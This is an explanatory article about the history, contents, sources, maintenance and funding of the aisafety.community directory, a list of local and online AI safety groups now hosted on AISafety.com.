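# The aisafety.community directory of local and online AI safety communities

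## How the directory began and how its entries were collected

The aisafety.community directory is a public list of groups that discuss or work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers university clubs, city groups, coworking spaces, reading groups, web forums, and servers on chat platforms such as Discord and Slack. Volunteers from Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a nonprofit and volunteer network, launched it in October 2022 as a table that readers could edit. It is now the Communities page of AISafety.com, a website that also lists courses, events, funders and other resources for people who want to contribute to the field.

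Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) began with one person, who publishes under the name plex. Its funding application from late 2023, *12 months funding for 3 people*, describes an all-volunteer group that had received no outside funding. plex, its only leader, had spent three years building resources like the directory full time at his own expense, and was stepping back from management to do research. AED asked for $110,250, most of it for three salaries of $30,000. In a separate fundraiser, which had brought in $13,965, Alignment Ecosystem Development (2024) listed the directory as one of ten projects, alongside a map of AI safety organisations, a calendar of training programmes and a deck of flashcards on who does what in the field.

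The other name on the launch post is zeshen, who was fairly new to AI safety at the time. A week after the launch, zeshen published *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* (2022), written during Refine, a programme for people starting out in alignment research (the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). In the guide's opening, zeshen recalls being confused by posts that assumed background a beginner did not have. zeshen later joined an AI Safety Camp project team that went on to found the AI Standards Lab.

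### What people had before the directory

In mid-2022, people who wanted to find these groups had to ask around, as Gunnar Zarncke did on 15 June on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning that also hosts much of the field's writing. He asked, "What are all the AI Alignment and AI Safety Communication Hubs?" The question appears in LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* index. Zarncke wrote that LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, were the obvious meeting points, but that another platform might suit some people better because of language, culture, size or preference.

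Zarncke started the answer himself by copying a handful of names from an earlier LessWrong post, including the Discord server of the YouTuber Rob Miles, a Slack workspace belonging to the organisation AI Safety Support, and EleutherAI, a collective of open-source AI researchers. He then added hubs he knew of, most of them only loosely about AI safety: the comment section of the blog Astral Codex Ten, a Berlin Slack with perhaps 30 members and one alignment project, and a few Google Groups, including one for his own Hamburg meetup, which he marked as having very low activity. Many of these places required an invitation, so he asked anyone suggesting more to say whether theirs did and how to get one.

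Few people replied, and much of what they named was closed to newcomers. People could join a new Slack for those working on the "alignment ecosystem" only by writing to plex. One commenter was about to open two more groups, one restricted to people who had directed at least $10,000 to alignment work. Another mentioned the Slack channels of two training programmes, which probably admitted only participants, and a Google group on technical AI safety from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. That commenter did not share the link to the Google group because they could not find how 80,000 Hours admitted people. The open suggestions included a subreddit and a chat space on the Matrix network.

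So a reader of the thread would have learned that many hubs existed, but not how to join several of them. Zarncke had at least identified what a newcomer needs to know about each one. The directory's entries now include those facts: the platform, how active the group is and whether it accepts strangers.

### The launch post

zeshen and plex announced the directory on LessWrong on 28 October 2022, four months after Zarncke's question, and cross-posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Their argument was short. The field had grown quickly, communities were appearing all over the world, both physically and online, and AED regarded a living document that listed them all as an easy win. A living document is one that people keep editing after publication, and LessWrong's moderators, who doubted that such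 documents stay current, did not promote the post to the front page at once.

In the post, plex and zeshen asked readers to join communities that interested them and to send the link to friends. They also asked readers to add any missing communities, which required an account with Coda, the online document and table software that held the list. Readers who belonged to a listed group were asked to improve its description, since plex and zeshen conceded that many descriptions were incomplete or out of date. Readers could also volunteer as maintainers or join AED's Discord server, where monthly calls matched volunteers with projects. The directory was incomplete at launch, and the plan was for members of the listed groups to do much of the remaining work.

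JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, who was part of the same circle of volunteers, provided the domain through ea.domains, AED's soon-to-launch list of web addresses reserved for future projects. AI Safety Support had for some time kept a similar internal document, a list of training programmes for its free career coaching calls. In January 2023, *Announcing aisafety.training* made a version of it public, with a form for additions and an email address for corrections. People could help maintain it through the AED Discord, where the same volunteers worked on aisafety.community.

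### The open table and the form

Anybody with a Coda account was supposed to be able to add a group from the first day, but some early attempts failed. A LessWrong reader tried to add the Discord server of MIRIx, a network of local groups connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the entry was gone when they reopened the page. The only warning was a small icon of a crossed-out disk, with a message that the changes were not saved and that the reader should copy the document to customise it. A second reader, on the Effective Altruism Forum, created an account and still could not change anything.

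The maintainers corrected the editing permissions and announced the fix, but the same LessWrong reader reported the same icon. The settings looked right, but editing also failed from a second account the maintainers used for testing. They wrote to Coda's support staff, gave the reader individual access in the meantime, and warned that they might have to move the list to another platform. Eventually a note on the Effective Altruism Forum said the problem was "actually fixed for real", but did not give the cause.

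It is hard to know how many entries were lost to the fault. Two people complained, but others may have entered a group and closed the page without learning that Coda had discarded the entry. If so, this probably happened soon after the announcement, when forum readers were most likely to be visiting for the first time.

Once editing worked, strangers contributed to the directory as its makers had hoped. In a list of updates, plex remarked with some delight that "unknown people are adding stuff" and moved several of the volunteers' entries nearer the top. plex also mentioned $1,000 of credit from the software company, enough to cover about three years of edit histories. Edit histories matter more for an open table than for most documents because they let a maintainer see and reverse a stranger's changes.

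One commenter on the launch post asked for a column separating online communities from in-person ones, and asked how to get AI Safety Australia and New Zealand onto the list. The maintainers added both the column and the group, and the directory still separates online and in-person communities.

plex's next round of updates included a form for adding entries, which spared contributors both the table and the Coda account. It also gave the first counts, at some point after the October 2022 launch: 49 online communities and, in a new section, 12 student groups. A form is still the way in. On AISafety.com, Bryce Robertson, who handles much of the site's upkeep, directs anyone with a correction or a new group to the form on the relevant page.

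plex did not break the 49 online communities down by how they had arrived, so what each route missed is a matter of inference. The open table and the form both depend on somebody who belongs to a group, or at least knows it, finding the directory and taking a few minutes over it. That favours groups whose members already read LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, and it seems likely to favour online communities in particular, since a Discord server may have hundreds of members who could add it while a new campus club has a few organisers. The form lowers the effort but does nothing for a group that has never heard of the list. What both do well is description, because the person writing the entry has often been in the room.

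### Lists that other people had already made

The 12 student groups came from a list belonging to AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), the introductory course that BlueDot Impact now runs as AI Safety Fundamentals. plex copied them and added fields for a website, a contact, a calendar and a mailing list. He was also in talks with that list's maintainer about syncing the two lists automatically. This made sense because otherwise each maintainer would have to find out separately when a group closed.

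mic, a LessWrong user who had written about student organising that summer, asked under the launch post whether the directory was meant to include university clubs, and mentioned having a list of about 40, most with no public presence online. The reply welcomed a link to any existing database of university groups and suggested where to put it in the table. The exchange ended there, and nothing in it shows that mic's groups were added. The student section that plex reported came from the AGISF list and was less than a third the size of mic's list.

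How much the directory missed as a result depends on which groups mic was counting. *AI Safety University Organizing*, which the LessWrong user agucova shared in October 2024, put the number of AI safety university groups at about 70, up from "nearly zero" a few years earlier. That seems inconsistent with mic's count of 40 in late 2022, probably because many AI safety groups began inside effective altruism clubs and separated later, as the 2024 post recounts. mic's own account of recruiting students, *AI safety university groups* (2022), draws on a programme at an effective altruism club at Georgia Tech. If mic's 40 were mostly clubs of that kind, the directory's 12 may have been a respectable share of the dedicated AI safety groups. If not, the directory started with only a minority of the student groups that one well-connected organiser could name.

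By the time of its 2024 fundraiser, Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) had also recently taken over the AI Safety Fundamentals index of local groups from Julia Karbing. AED described it as an index of groups that the course endorsed as ways to get more involved. The course's website also linked to the directory. AED now maintained both lists, so it at least no longer had to negotiate with another maintainer about keeping the two consistent.

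The other transfer came from agucova. When Robertson added a map of in-person communities to AISafety.com, he thanked agucova for supplying "a number of entries". agucova was in a good position to have them, having posted in April 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism's search for a co-founder to lead a new organisation supporting AI safety groups. *AISafety.com*, the post that introduced the website, also credits agucova as a volunteer.

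Unlike the open table, imports bring in many groups at once, including groups whose organisers have never seen the directory, but they are limited to the groups that whoever made the original list chose to include. A course provider, for example, knows the groups that teach its course but is less likely to know a reading group that chose its own papers or a city meetup with no interest in teaching.

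Other lists may also be the main source of entries for groups that have no web page. *In-person AI safety communities*, the directory's page as of March 2026, marks 18 student groups as having no website. Most of those entries give little more than a university, a city and a country, in the same order. Organisers filling in a form separately would be unlikely to write such similar entries, which suggests that someone copied them from a single list, perhaps agucova's or a later version of mic's, although the page does not credit one. These entries are also the least helpful to newcomers, who may have no link to follow.

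### Announcements on forums

Finally, when somebody announces a new group on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, a maintainer who sees the post can add the group without waiting for a submission. Robertson has done this and replied with comments such as "Nice, added to the AI Safety Map and AISafety.com Communities page". He has left similar comments about events and funders. The comment also lets the group's founders know they are listed, so they can correct any errors in the entry.

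Reading the forums probably catches new groups earlier than any other method, because a group's launch post is often its first public sign. For example, AI Safety Hub Serbia announced its soft launch on LessWrong in October 2023, and a maintainer who reads the forum would see a post like that within days. The method is limited because the forums are mostly in English and reach people who are already interested in the subject. A student club has little reason to announce itself there when its prospective members are all on one campus. At Georgia Tech, by mic's account, much of the publicity went out through university mailing lists, which the maintainer of a worldwide directory wouldn't see.

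## What a newcomer finds in the directory and how people are sent to it

### What an entry shows

Each entry in the directory gives the group's name, a description of a sentence or two, the platform, an activity level and a focus. The platform is "Local" for a group that meets in person, or the name of an online service such as Discord, Telegram or WhatsApp, and many groups have more than one. The activity level is "Very active", "Active", "Semi-active" or "Inactive". The focus is either mainly or partly on AI safety. *Communities*, the directory's page as it stood on 30 March 2026, opens by recommending that readers join a few groups. This copy comes from a version of AISafety.com that developers put online to test changes, so the live page may have differed slightly.

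A newcomer would probably look at the platform first, because it determines whether they can attend. The activity level is a rough guide to whether anybody will answer a message, since the page doesn't define its four levels. AI Safety Tokyo is labeled "Very active" though its study group meets once a month, while the AISafety.com Reading Group meets every two weeks and is labeled only "Active". The label may reflect chat traffic or other events as well as meetings.

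The focus field shows how much a group discusses topics other than AI safety. EA Corner, the main Discord server for effective altruism, has a partial focus, and its members discuss AI safety in the channel on global catastrophic risks. Someone who joins only for AI safety will have to ignore most of the server.

The directory has no field for who may join, so newcomers have to read each group's description. Three of the online groups admit people only by invitation: BlueDot Impact's Slack for people on its courses, a Discord server called Cyborgism, and a Slack for people building AI safety resources. Two Facebook groups have almost the same name. AI Safety Discussion is mainly for people who already know machine learning or AI safety, while beginners belong in AI Safety Discussion (Open).

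### Two students using the list

A student in Toronto has three in-person groups to choose from. The directory labels all three as very active and mainly about AI safety, so the student has to choose by their descriptions. The Toronto AI Safety Student Initiative, at the University of Toronto, runs introductory fellowships and works on governance and technical research. Toronto AI Safety holds informal presentations, debates and coding sessions. Trajectory Labs is a downtown coworking and events space. The Student Initiative is a good first choice for a beginner at the university, who could look at its Discord server before attending. Trajectory Labs would suit someone who already works on AI safety and needs a desk.

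A student in Lima will find no group in Peru on the list. The best match is probably IA Safety, a very active Spanish-language community that holds monthly meetups and connects Spanish speakers worldwide. A Spanish-language Slack for effective altruism and rationality (a movement, centred on LessWrong, of people trying to reason better) is also very active and focuses partly on AI safety. The directory labels the Latin American Network for AI Safety inactive, so the student knows not to wait for a reply from it. The student could also join the AI Alignment Slack, which has channels for local groups, and ask whether anyone else is in Peru.

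*Join a community*, a page on the sister website AISafety.info, which answers questions about AI safety, suggests another option for people in this position. They can try a local effective altruism or rationalist group, since AI safety is a major topic in both movements. The directory is not much help in finding one because it lists hardly any ordinary city chapters of either movement, although it does include a Discord server that helps people arrange rationality meetups around the world.

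Some students will find a group in their city that has stopped meeting. Munich AI Alignment is inactive, for example, so a student there would be better off writing to Safe AI Germany, a very active national organisation with a Slack workspace.

### The list in March 2026

The page gives no totals, so the figures in this section are hand counts made for this reference. On 30 March 2026 the directory had 213 entries. In the table, "in-person" groups are those whose platforms include "Local".

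| Activity level | In-person | Online | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very active | 53 | 23 | 76 |
| Active | 74 | 20 | 94 |
| Semi-active | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Inactive | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Total | 150 | 63 | 213 |

The in-person figure is slightly too low. AI Safety Poland is listed with only Facebook as its platform and a Montreal meetup group with only "Other", so both count as online here even though each serves a particular place. A student in Warsaw who looked only at "Local" entries would miss the Polish group.

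Most of the growth since plex's first counts seems to have been among in-person groups. The number of online entries had risen only from 49 to 63 by March 2026, and nine of the 63 were inactive. Roughly half of the 150 in-person entries were university groups, more than six times the 12 plex first counted. plex gave no early figure for city groups, so their growth is harder to judge.

In-person groups are concentrated in rich countries. Europe has 52, the United States has 43 and Canada has eight. Asia, counting Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, has 18. Australia and New Zealand together have ten, as many as the Netherlands alone. Latin America has nine and Africa has five. The remaining five, such as the protest movement PauseAI, have no single region.

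These numbers overstate the coverage in some of the places with the fewest groups. Eighteen student groups have the note "no website", including all three Nigerian entries, the only Italian entry and two of the four Indian ones, though 15 of the 18 are marked "Active" or "Very active". A student in Lagos can learn that Lagos State University has an apparently active group, but the entry's text gives no way to contact it, so the student would have to ask around on campus or in one of the large online groups.

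The directory began on English-language forums, but some of its online communities use other languages. Six are Russian-language Telegram groups, including one for readers of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction popular among rationalists. Another is a French-language Discord server.

AI safety is the main focus of 180 entries and a partial focus of 33. About half of the 33 are effective altruism or rationality groups, including the two movements' main forums, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, and a hotel in England that gives free board to people working on projects to improve the world. Others work on AI ethics, such as a group in Christchurch, New Zealand, that also covers AI safety. Including all of these makes sense, since a stricter list would have to leave out LessWrong, but it means the total of 213 overstates the number of AI safety groups in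 the strict sense. There are 166 active entries whose main focus is AI safety.

### The map of in-person groups

The list is in neither alphabetical nor geographical order. A student group at Oxford comes just before a worldwide Spanish-language community, followed by entries for Tokyo and Buenos Aires. Readers can search the list, but a map works better for someone who doesn't know the name of their nearest group or which nearby city might have one.

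Bryce Robertson announced an interactive map of the in-person groups, which then numbered over 100, in *Bryce Robertson's Shortform*, his thread of short posts on LessWrong. The date was probably 13 May 2025. The announcement promises updates, so it is most likely the comment from that day that links to Robertson's earlier comment on how often the site's lists would be checked. He hoped the map would help newcomers find their nearest group and let established members meet people when they travelled. It would also show how communities were spread around the world. The searchable list stayed on the page below the map.

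One reader got an error message where the map should have been. Robertson suspected a browser extension and offered to investigate privately. The reader thought the Brave browser might be the cause and suggested adding a message to the page for others with the same problem.

### How people reach the directory

The most obvious way to reach the directory is through AISafety.com's front page, where a block headed "Join a community" links to the full list. According to *AISafety.com*, the site's makers designed it as an entry point for newcomers. In a test copy from March 2026, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, the same block also has a button for joining one group, the AI Alignment Slack, which it promotes as the "largest real-time community". This is a sensible default for visitors who want to talk to somebody today, but those who press the button may never open the directory,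 and so may not learn of a group that meets in their own city.

Many regular users also knew of only one or two of the site's ten resource pages when the team interviewed or observed them before a redesign, according to *New homepage for AI safety resources*. They often found the other pages useful once shown them. The redesign made the pages more prominent in the top navigation bar, and the team was considering a chatbot that would direct people to resources based on their goals, skills and location. Such a chatbot could help the directory in particular, because location matters more for it than for most of the other lists.

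People can also find the directory through a link on the AI Safety Fundamentals website, which Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) mentioned in its fundraiser. Someone finishing a course is a good candidate for a local group because they know the basics and may no longer have a weekly discussion to attend. Announcements of AED's other projects may also have sent people to the directory, but *Announcing aisafety training* mentioned it in a call for volunteers, which was more likely to reach potential maintainers than people looking for a group.

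Writers outside the team also recommend the directory. In May 2025 Ben and Severin, who ran practice sessions for talking to the public about AI risk, published an overview of outreach groups on the Effective Altruism Forum. They referred readers who wanted a comprehensive list of communities to the directory's page on AISafety.com. For readers unsure where to begin, they suggested AI Safety Quest, which offers personal guidance.

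The overview also gives advice that the directory's labels cannot. Ben and Severin found ControlAI's plan for preventing superintelligence the most convincing of those they covered, but thought it was not yet ready for large numbers of volunteers. They judged PauseAI the best equipped to take in new members. The directory lists both groups as "Very active", with a main focus on AI safety. Three of the six organisations in the overview (EncodeAI, StopAI and the separate American branch of PauseAI) had no entry of their own in the directory in March 2026. Few people may have followed the link, since the post had a score of 11 and no comments.

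Linda Linsefors, who keeps a long page of links for people entering the field, sends readers to AISafety.com for courses and events. The page, last updated in December 2024, also has a link called "List of communities", which may well lead to the directory, though this is unconfirmed.

LessWrong could have been a much larger source of visitors. In 2022 a commenter on the launch post complained that the announcement had appeared twice, collected about 30 upvotes each time and quickly dropped out of sight. The commenter had forgotten it after the first time and suspected that most people had missed it both times. They liked the idea of a banner for the directory at the top of LessWrong but called it a "temporary band-aid solution". They wanted the site's structure to steer more people to in-person groups, because they found the existing events tab "extremely easy to miss".

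The reply on behalf of AED said the post looked like a repost because the moderators had delayed promoting it. LessWrong already had a Community section in its sidebar to direct people to groups, "which seems pretty good".

The commenter seems to have had the stronger argument, since they had complained that people overlook links at the side of the page and the person who replied offered another link there. Further down the thread, an organiser of an online effective altruism group found that LessWrong's group pages were only for hosting events, so a reading group could not use them to keep a lasting presence on the site, with its own posts and members. The directory gives such a group a permanent entry, but this only helps people who already know to look for it.

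### Evidence that people use it

The earliest evidence of use comes from plex, who wrote in the same update that gave the first counts that the directory was "still getting consistent traffic". plex was pleased to see people using it but gave no traffic figure, and a comment made so soon after the launch is weak evidence of use in later years.

At least one reader found groups that were new to them, commenting under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of plex and zeshen's launch post, "This is awesome! Lots of groups I hadn't heard of." This is better evidence than general praise because the reader had evidently looked through the list and learned from it, though it doesn't show whether they joined any of the groups. The reader was a regular on a forum where many such groups advertise, so a newcomer would presumably have found even more that was unfamiliar.

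Later comments are about AISafety.com as a whole. After the redesign, one person wrote that they had already used the site extensively, and another felt "significantly more comfortable" referring professionals to it, but neither mentioned the directory. When the site launched, its makers had sought more precise answers in *AISafety.com* by asking readers for the percentage chance that they would use the site within a year, the chance that they would send it to someone else, and which of its lists they would use. The last question could have separated demand for the directory from demand for courses or jobs, though the answers would still have been predictions by forum readers.

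Traffic figures for AISafety.com would have a similar weakness, because they would cover all ten resource pages, and the team's user research suggests that many regular visitors come for just one or two of them. Even visits to the directory's page would not show how many people later attended a meeting.

Neither AED nor AISafety.com appears to have published a count of people who joined a group through the directory. These people would be hard to count from the website alone, because they join the groups elsewhere, such as on Discord, on WhatsApp or in person on a campus. The groups would have to ask new members how they heard about them and pass the answers back.

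## How the directory has been kept up to date

LessWrong's moderators had doubted that the directory would stay current. In a comment under the launch post, someone replying for AED called upkeep "one of our top priorities" and wrote that AED had "demonstrated that we're serious about trying to fix this problem", but didn't say how. Whatever AED had done presumably satisfied the moderators, who eventually promoted the post, but it was too early to know whether volunteers would still be checking entries years later.

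### Upkeep by volunteers

After the launch, plex reported in the comments under the post that the volunteers had simplified the table's columns by putting each group's link in its name. They had also moved a project that was no longer active to the bottom and noted whom to ask for access to an invite-only Slack. The list moved to AISafety.com in 2024, before the software credit that paid for edit histories ran out.

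The entry for EA Gather Town, an online space where effective altruists work alongside each other, needed more attention than the rest because its invite link broke every month. The volunteers added a note about the problem and told readers to go through Discord instead. This was better than adding a new link, which someone would have had to replace the following month. The Discord invite in plex and zeshen's announcement also expired. A reader reported this on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, and someone replied with an invite that worked.

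Meanwhile, AED was taking on more lists. A commenter on the launch post asked for a similar inventory of AI safety companies and nonprofits, and AED soon set up a basic version, warning that it would "need upkeep". By 2024, many of AED's own projects were lists that needed checking.

### The move to AISafety.com

Søren Elverlin, who runs the AISafety.com Reading Group, had owned the AISafety.com domain since 2017. On 18 May 2024 he, plex, Bryce Robertson and the designer Melissa Samworth announced a rebuilt website at that address in *AISafety.com*. The team adapted its communities list from AED's directory and also took its map of organisations and lists of events and volunteer projects from AED. Elverlin led the project and paid for it himself. The team did not accept donations, and most of the people credited were volunteers.

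The move also changed how people corrected entries. In Coda, a visitor who noticed a dead link could replace it immediately. On AISafety.com, readers send corrections through a form. This protects the list from careless edits, but mistakes stay up until someone on the team fixes them.

### Scheduled checks

In the first months on the new site, the team mostly updated entries when it happened to learn of a change. On 8 January 2025, Robertson (2025) announced a schedule in *Bryce Robertson's Quick takes* so that nothing would "slip through the cracks". The schedule set a minimum update frequency for each of the site's pages, and the team would still make corrections between scheduled updates.

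| Page | Planned checks |
|---|---|
| Communities | General sweep every three months; "maybe" a request to organisers every six |
| Volunteer projects | General sweep every three months; request to owners of active projects every six |
| Events and training | Search for new listings twice a week; check for new dates and changed deadlines every two weeks |
| Funders | Check whether applications are open every two weeks; general sweep every three months |
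| Map of organisations | Check for broken links every month; general sweep every three months |

A general sweep is a check of every entry on a page. The longer interval for communities makes sense because someone who misses a funder's deadline may wait months for the next one, while a reading group will usually still be there next month. If a group closes at a random point between two sweeps, its entry will be wrong for about six weeks on average before the next scheduled check.

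Checking every three months is too infrequent for invite links, though. A link that breaks every month, as EA Gather Town's did, would work for one month after each sweep and then stay broken for two. The map of organisations was supposed to get a monthly check for broken links, but the communities list would probably have benefited more from one, since so many of its entries lead to Discord or WhatsApp.

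A sweep can also miss that a group has stopped meeting, because its website may stay up for years and a chat server stays open even when nobody is posting. The 18 student groups marked "no website" are even harder to check. Asking the organisers would settle most of these cases, but this was the only step in the schedule marked "maybe".

Robertson did not say why he was surer about asking project owners, but a likely reason is that there were far fewer projects than groups. *Volunteer projects* (2026), the site's page of projects looking for help, had 18 marked active in March 2026. The directory had 194 groups that were not marked inactive. Writing to all of those groups twice a year, and following up with those that didn't answer, would be much more work.

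A reader of the schedule pointed out that few visitors would know about it. Each page had a "Last updated" date, but in such an unusual place that the reader found it only by accident, when they were about to suggest adding one. They recommended moving the date to the top of the page. Robertson put it under the title of every resource page, where it still appears in the March 2026 copy of the directory.

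The date of the page's last update is useful mainly as a sign that somebody is maintaining it. The update could have been a full review or one spelling correction, and individual entries have no dates, so a student can't tell when anyone last checked the group they want to join.

### How entries go out of date

Many groups depend on one or two people. According to its directory entry, AI Safety Uppsala, a student group in Sweden, is inactive because its original organiser no longer has time for it. Student groups are especially vulnerable because their organisers graduate.

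Other groups lose their purpose. Visible Thoughts was a Discord server for people working towards a prize from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and AI Alignment Awards was for entrants to a contest. Both are now inactive. Ithaka Berlin, a shared house, is on hold because the city has another active one, Aurea. The Slack for people building the "alignment ecosystem" was new when Gunnar Zarncke asked for hubs in mid-2022. It has also gone quiet, though its entry still invites suitable people to email plex.

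That entry shows how a description can go out of date when only the label is updated. EA Gather Town, now listed as EA Gather, is described as "always-active" but labelled "Semi-active". AI Safety for Lawyers is also labelled "Semi-active", but its description still calls it a new group. Where the two disagree, the label is probably more reliable, because a maintainer would change it first when reviewing the entries.

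Differences between two copies of the directory give some idea of what the maintainers change. An undated copy of *In-person AI safety communities* is probably the older, because it has two entries for what looks like the same student group at BITS Pilani, an Indian university. The copy dated 30 March 2026 has only one. It also includes Frankfurt AI Safety, a San Francisco coworking space called Mox, and a community for AI safety researchers in India, none of which are in the undated copy. The group at the University of California, Irvine, has a new name in the dated copy.

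Some labels also differ. The Cambridge Long View Initiative and Positive Impact Society Erasmus, a student group in Rotterdam, are "Active" in the undated copy and "Inactive" in the March one. AI Safety East Africa goes from "Active" to "Semi-active". A sweep should produce changes like these, but tips from readers could also explain them.

### Why inactive groups stay on the list

Twelve of the 19 inactive groups in the March copy are listed together near the bottom, much as the volunteers arranged the table in 2022. AED does not seem to have published its reasons for keeping inactive groups, but there are some good reasons to keep them.

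An old forum post may still recommend Safe AI London, for example. Someone who looks it up in the directory will learn that it is inactive and can try AI Safety London, which is very active. If the maintainers had deleted the entry, the same person might have waited a week for a reply from the group, or submitted it as missing from the directory. The note about Uppsala could even help revive the group there, because a student who reads that the club lacked an organiser with enough time may be able to take on the role.

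The maintainers seem to delete some entries. Besides the duplicate, seven groups in the undated copy are missing from the March one. Three were student groups without websites, at Sorbonne University, Ohio State University and the University of Bristol. Readers lose little from these deletions, since the entries gave no way to contact the groups. But the maintainers don't always delete such groups. One at the University of Waterloo also has no website and is still listed, labelled inactive. Two more of the missing groups, including a Warwick student society for people interested in AI generally, had no focus recorded, so the maintainers may have decided that they fell outside the directory's scope.

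### Old information on other sites

Updating the directory doesn't correct numbers and links that other people have already copied. A draft of the "Join a community" page on AISafety.info, stored in May 2026, lists about 60 in-person AI safety groups, well under half the number in the directory two months earlier. Its editor had evidently kept an old figure, though the draft may never have replaced the live page.

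In its 2024 fundraiser, AED linked to the index of local groups it had taken over, which was hosted on the AI Safety Fundamentals website. AED could maintain the index but did not control the website. By November 2025 at the latest, AI Safety Fundamentals was instead using the page at that address to advertise a community of more than 2,000 people who had taken its courses.

Linking to the directory instead of copying it avoids both problems. 80,000 Hours' *Meet people* recommends joining a local group and links to the Communities page on AISafety.com, where readers can find one, so 80,000 Hours doesn't have to correct its page when a group closes.

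### Who does the work and who pays for it

For its first years, the directory depended on unpaid work and savings. Alignment Ecosystem Development held a fundraiser in 2024 so that some volunteers could take on full-time roles, but it raised less than half of one of the salaries in its earlier funding application.

AED received a larger sum in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $91,000 in general support for AED from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The grant was a small part of the $34.33 million recommended in that round, but more than six times what the fundraiser had brought in.

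*About us*, a draft page for AISafety.com stored in April 2026, lists the site's funding as about $100,000 a year, all from the same fund. The money pays for one full-time and one part-time salary, counted as 1.25 employees, and for costs such as hosting. More than 30 volunteers help with particular projects, mostly in development, design and user research. The draft still had placeholder text for plex's biography, but its figures are consistent with the 2025 grant.

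A staff of this size should be able to keep the directory up to date. If checking an entry takes five minutes, a sweep of all 213 would take about 18 hours, and four sweeps a year would take about 70. Writing to organisers would take more time, and the same people also look after nine other resource pages and a newsletter. The greater risk is probably that so much of the work depends on Robertson. He wrote the schedule, answers readers and organises the hackathons, and his post relies on a single funder.

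Volunteers could share the upkeep, but the team has mostly looked for other kinds of help. In March 2026 *Volunteer projects* sought volunteers for the website's user research, promotion, search ranking and code, but did not mention checking entries. The same page listed AED's monthly volunteer call as "Paused". Those calls had been one way to find maintainers when the directory launched.

The team also meets volunteers in person once a year. *AISafety.com Hackathon 2025* (2025) invited people to spend four days that September at the Hogwarts School of Alignment and Rationality, a venue in Kent. One track was for updating the site's existing resources, and the skills wanted included data collection and review. Participants could also work on design, promotion or code. About two months later, the team announced the redesign in *New homepage for AI safety resources*.

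The next hackathon was planned for 17–20 September 2026 at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, which is also listed in the directory. *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*, a post from that summer, called for people skilled in product management, design, development and outreach. This time the team did not ask specifically for people to collect or review data, although participants could choose their own projects.

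It is unclear how the 2026 hackathon affected the directory. As of 5 November 2026, Robertson's forum profile listed no post about its results. He was still working on the site, and about three weeks earlier he had set up feeds for its events and training newsletters after a reader asked for one. The latest known update date for the Communities page is 30 March 2026, but that comes from a test copy, and the live page may well have changed since.
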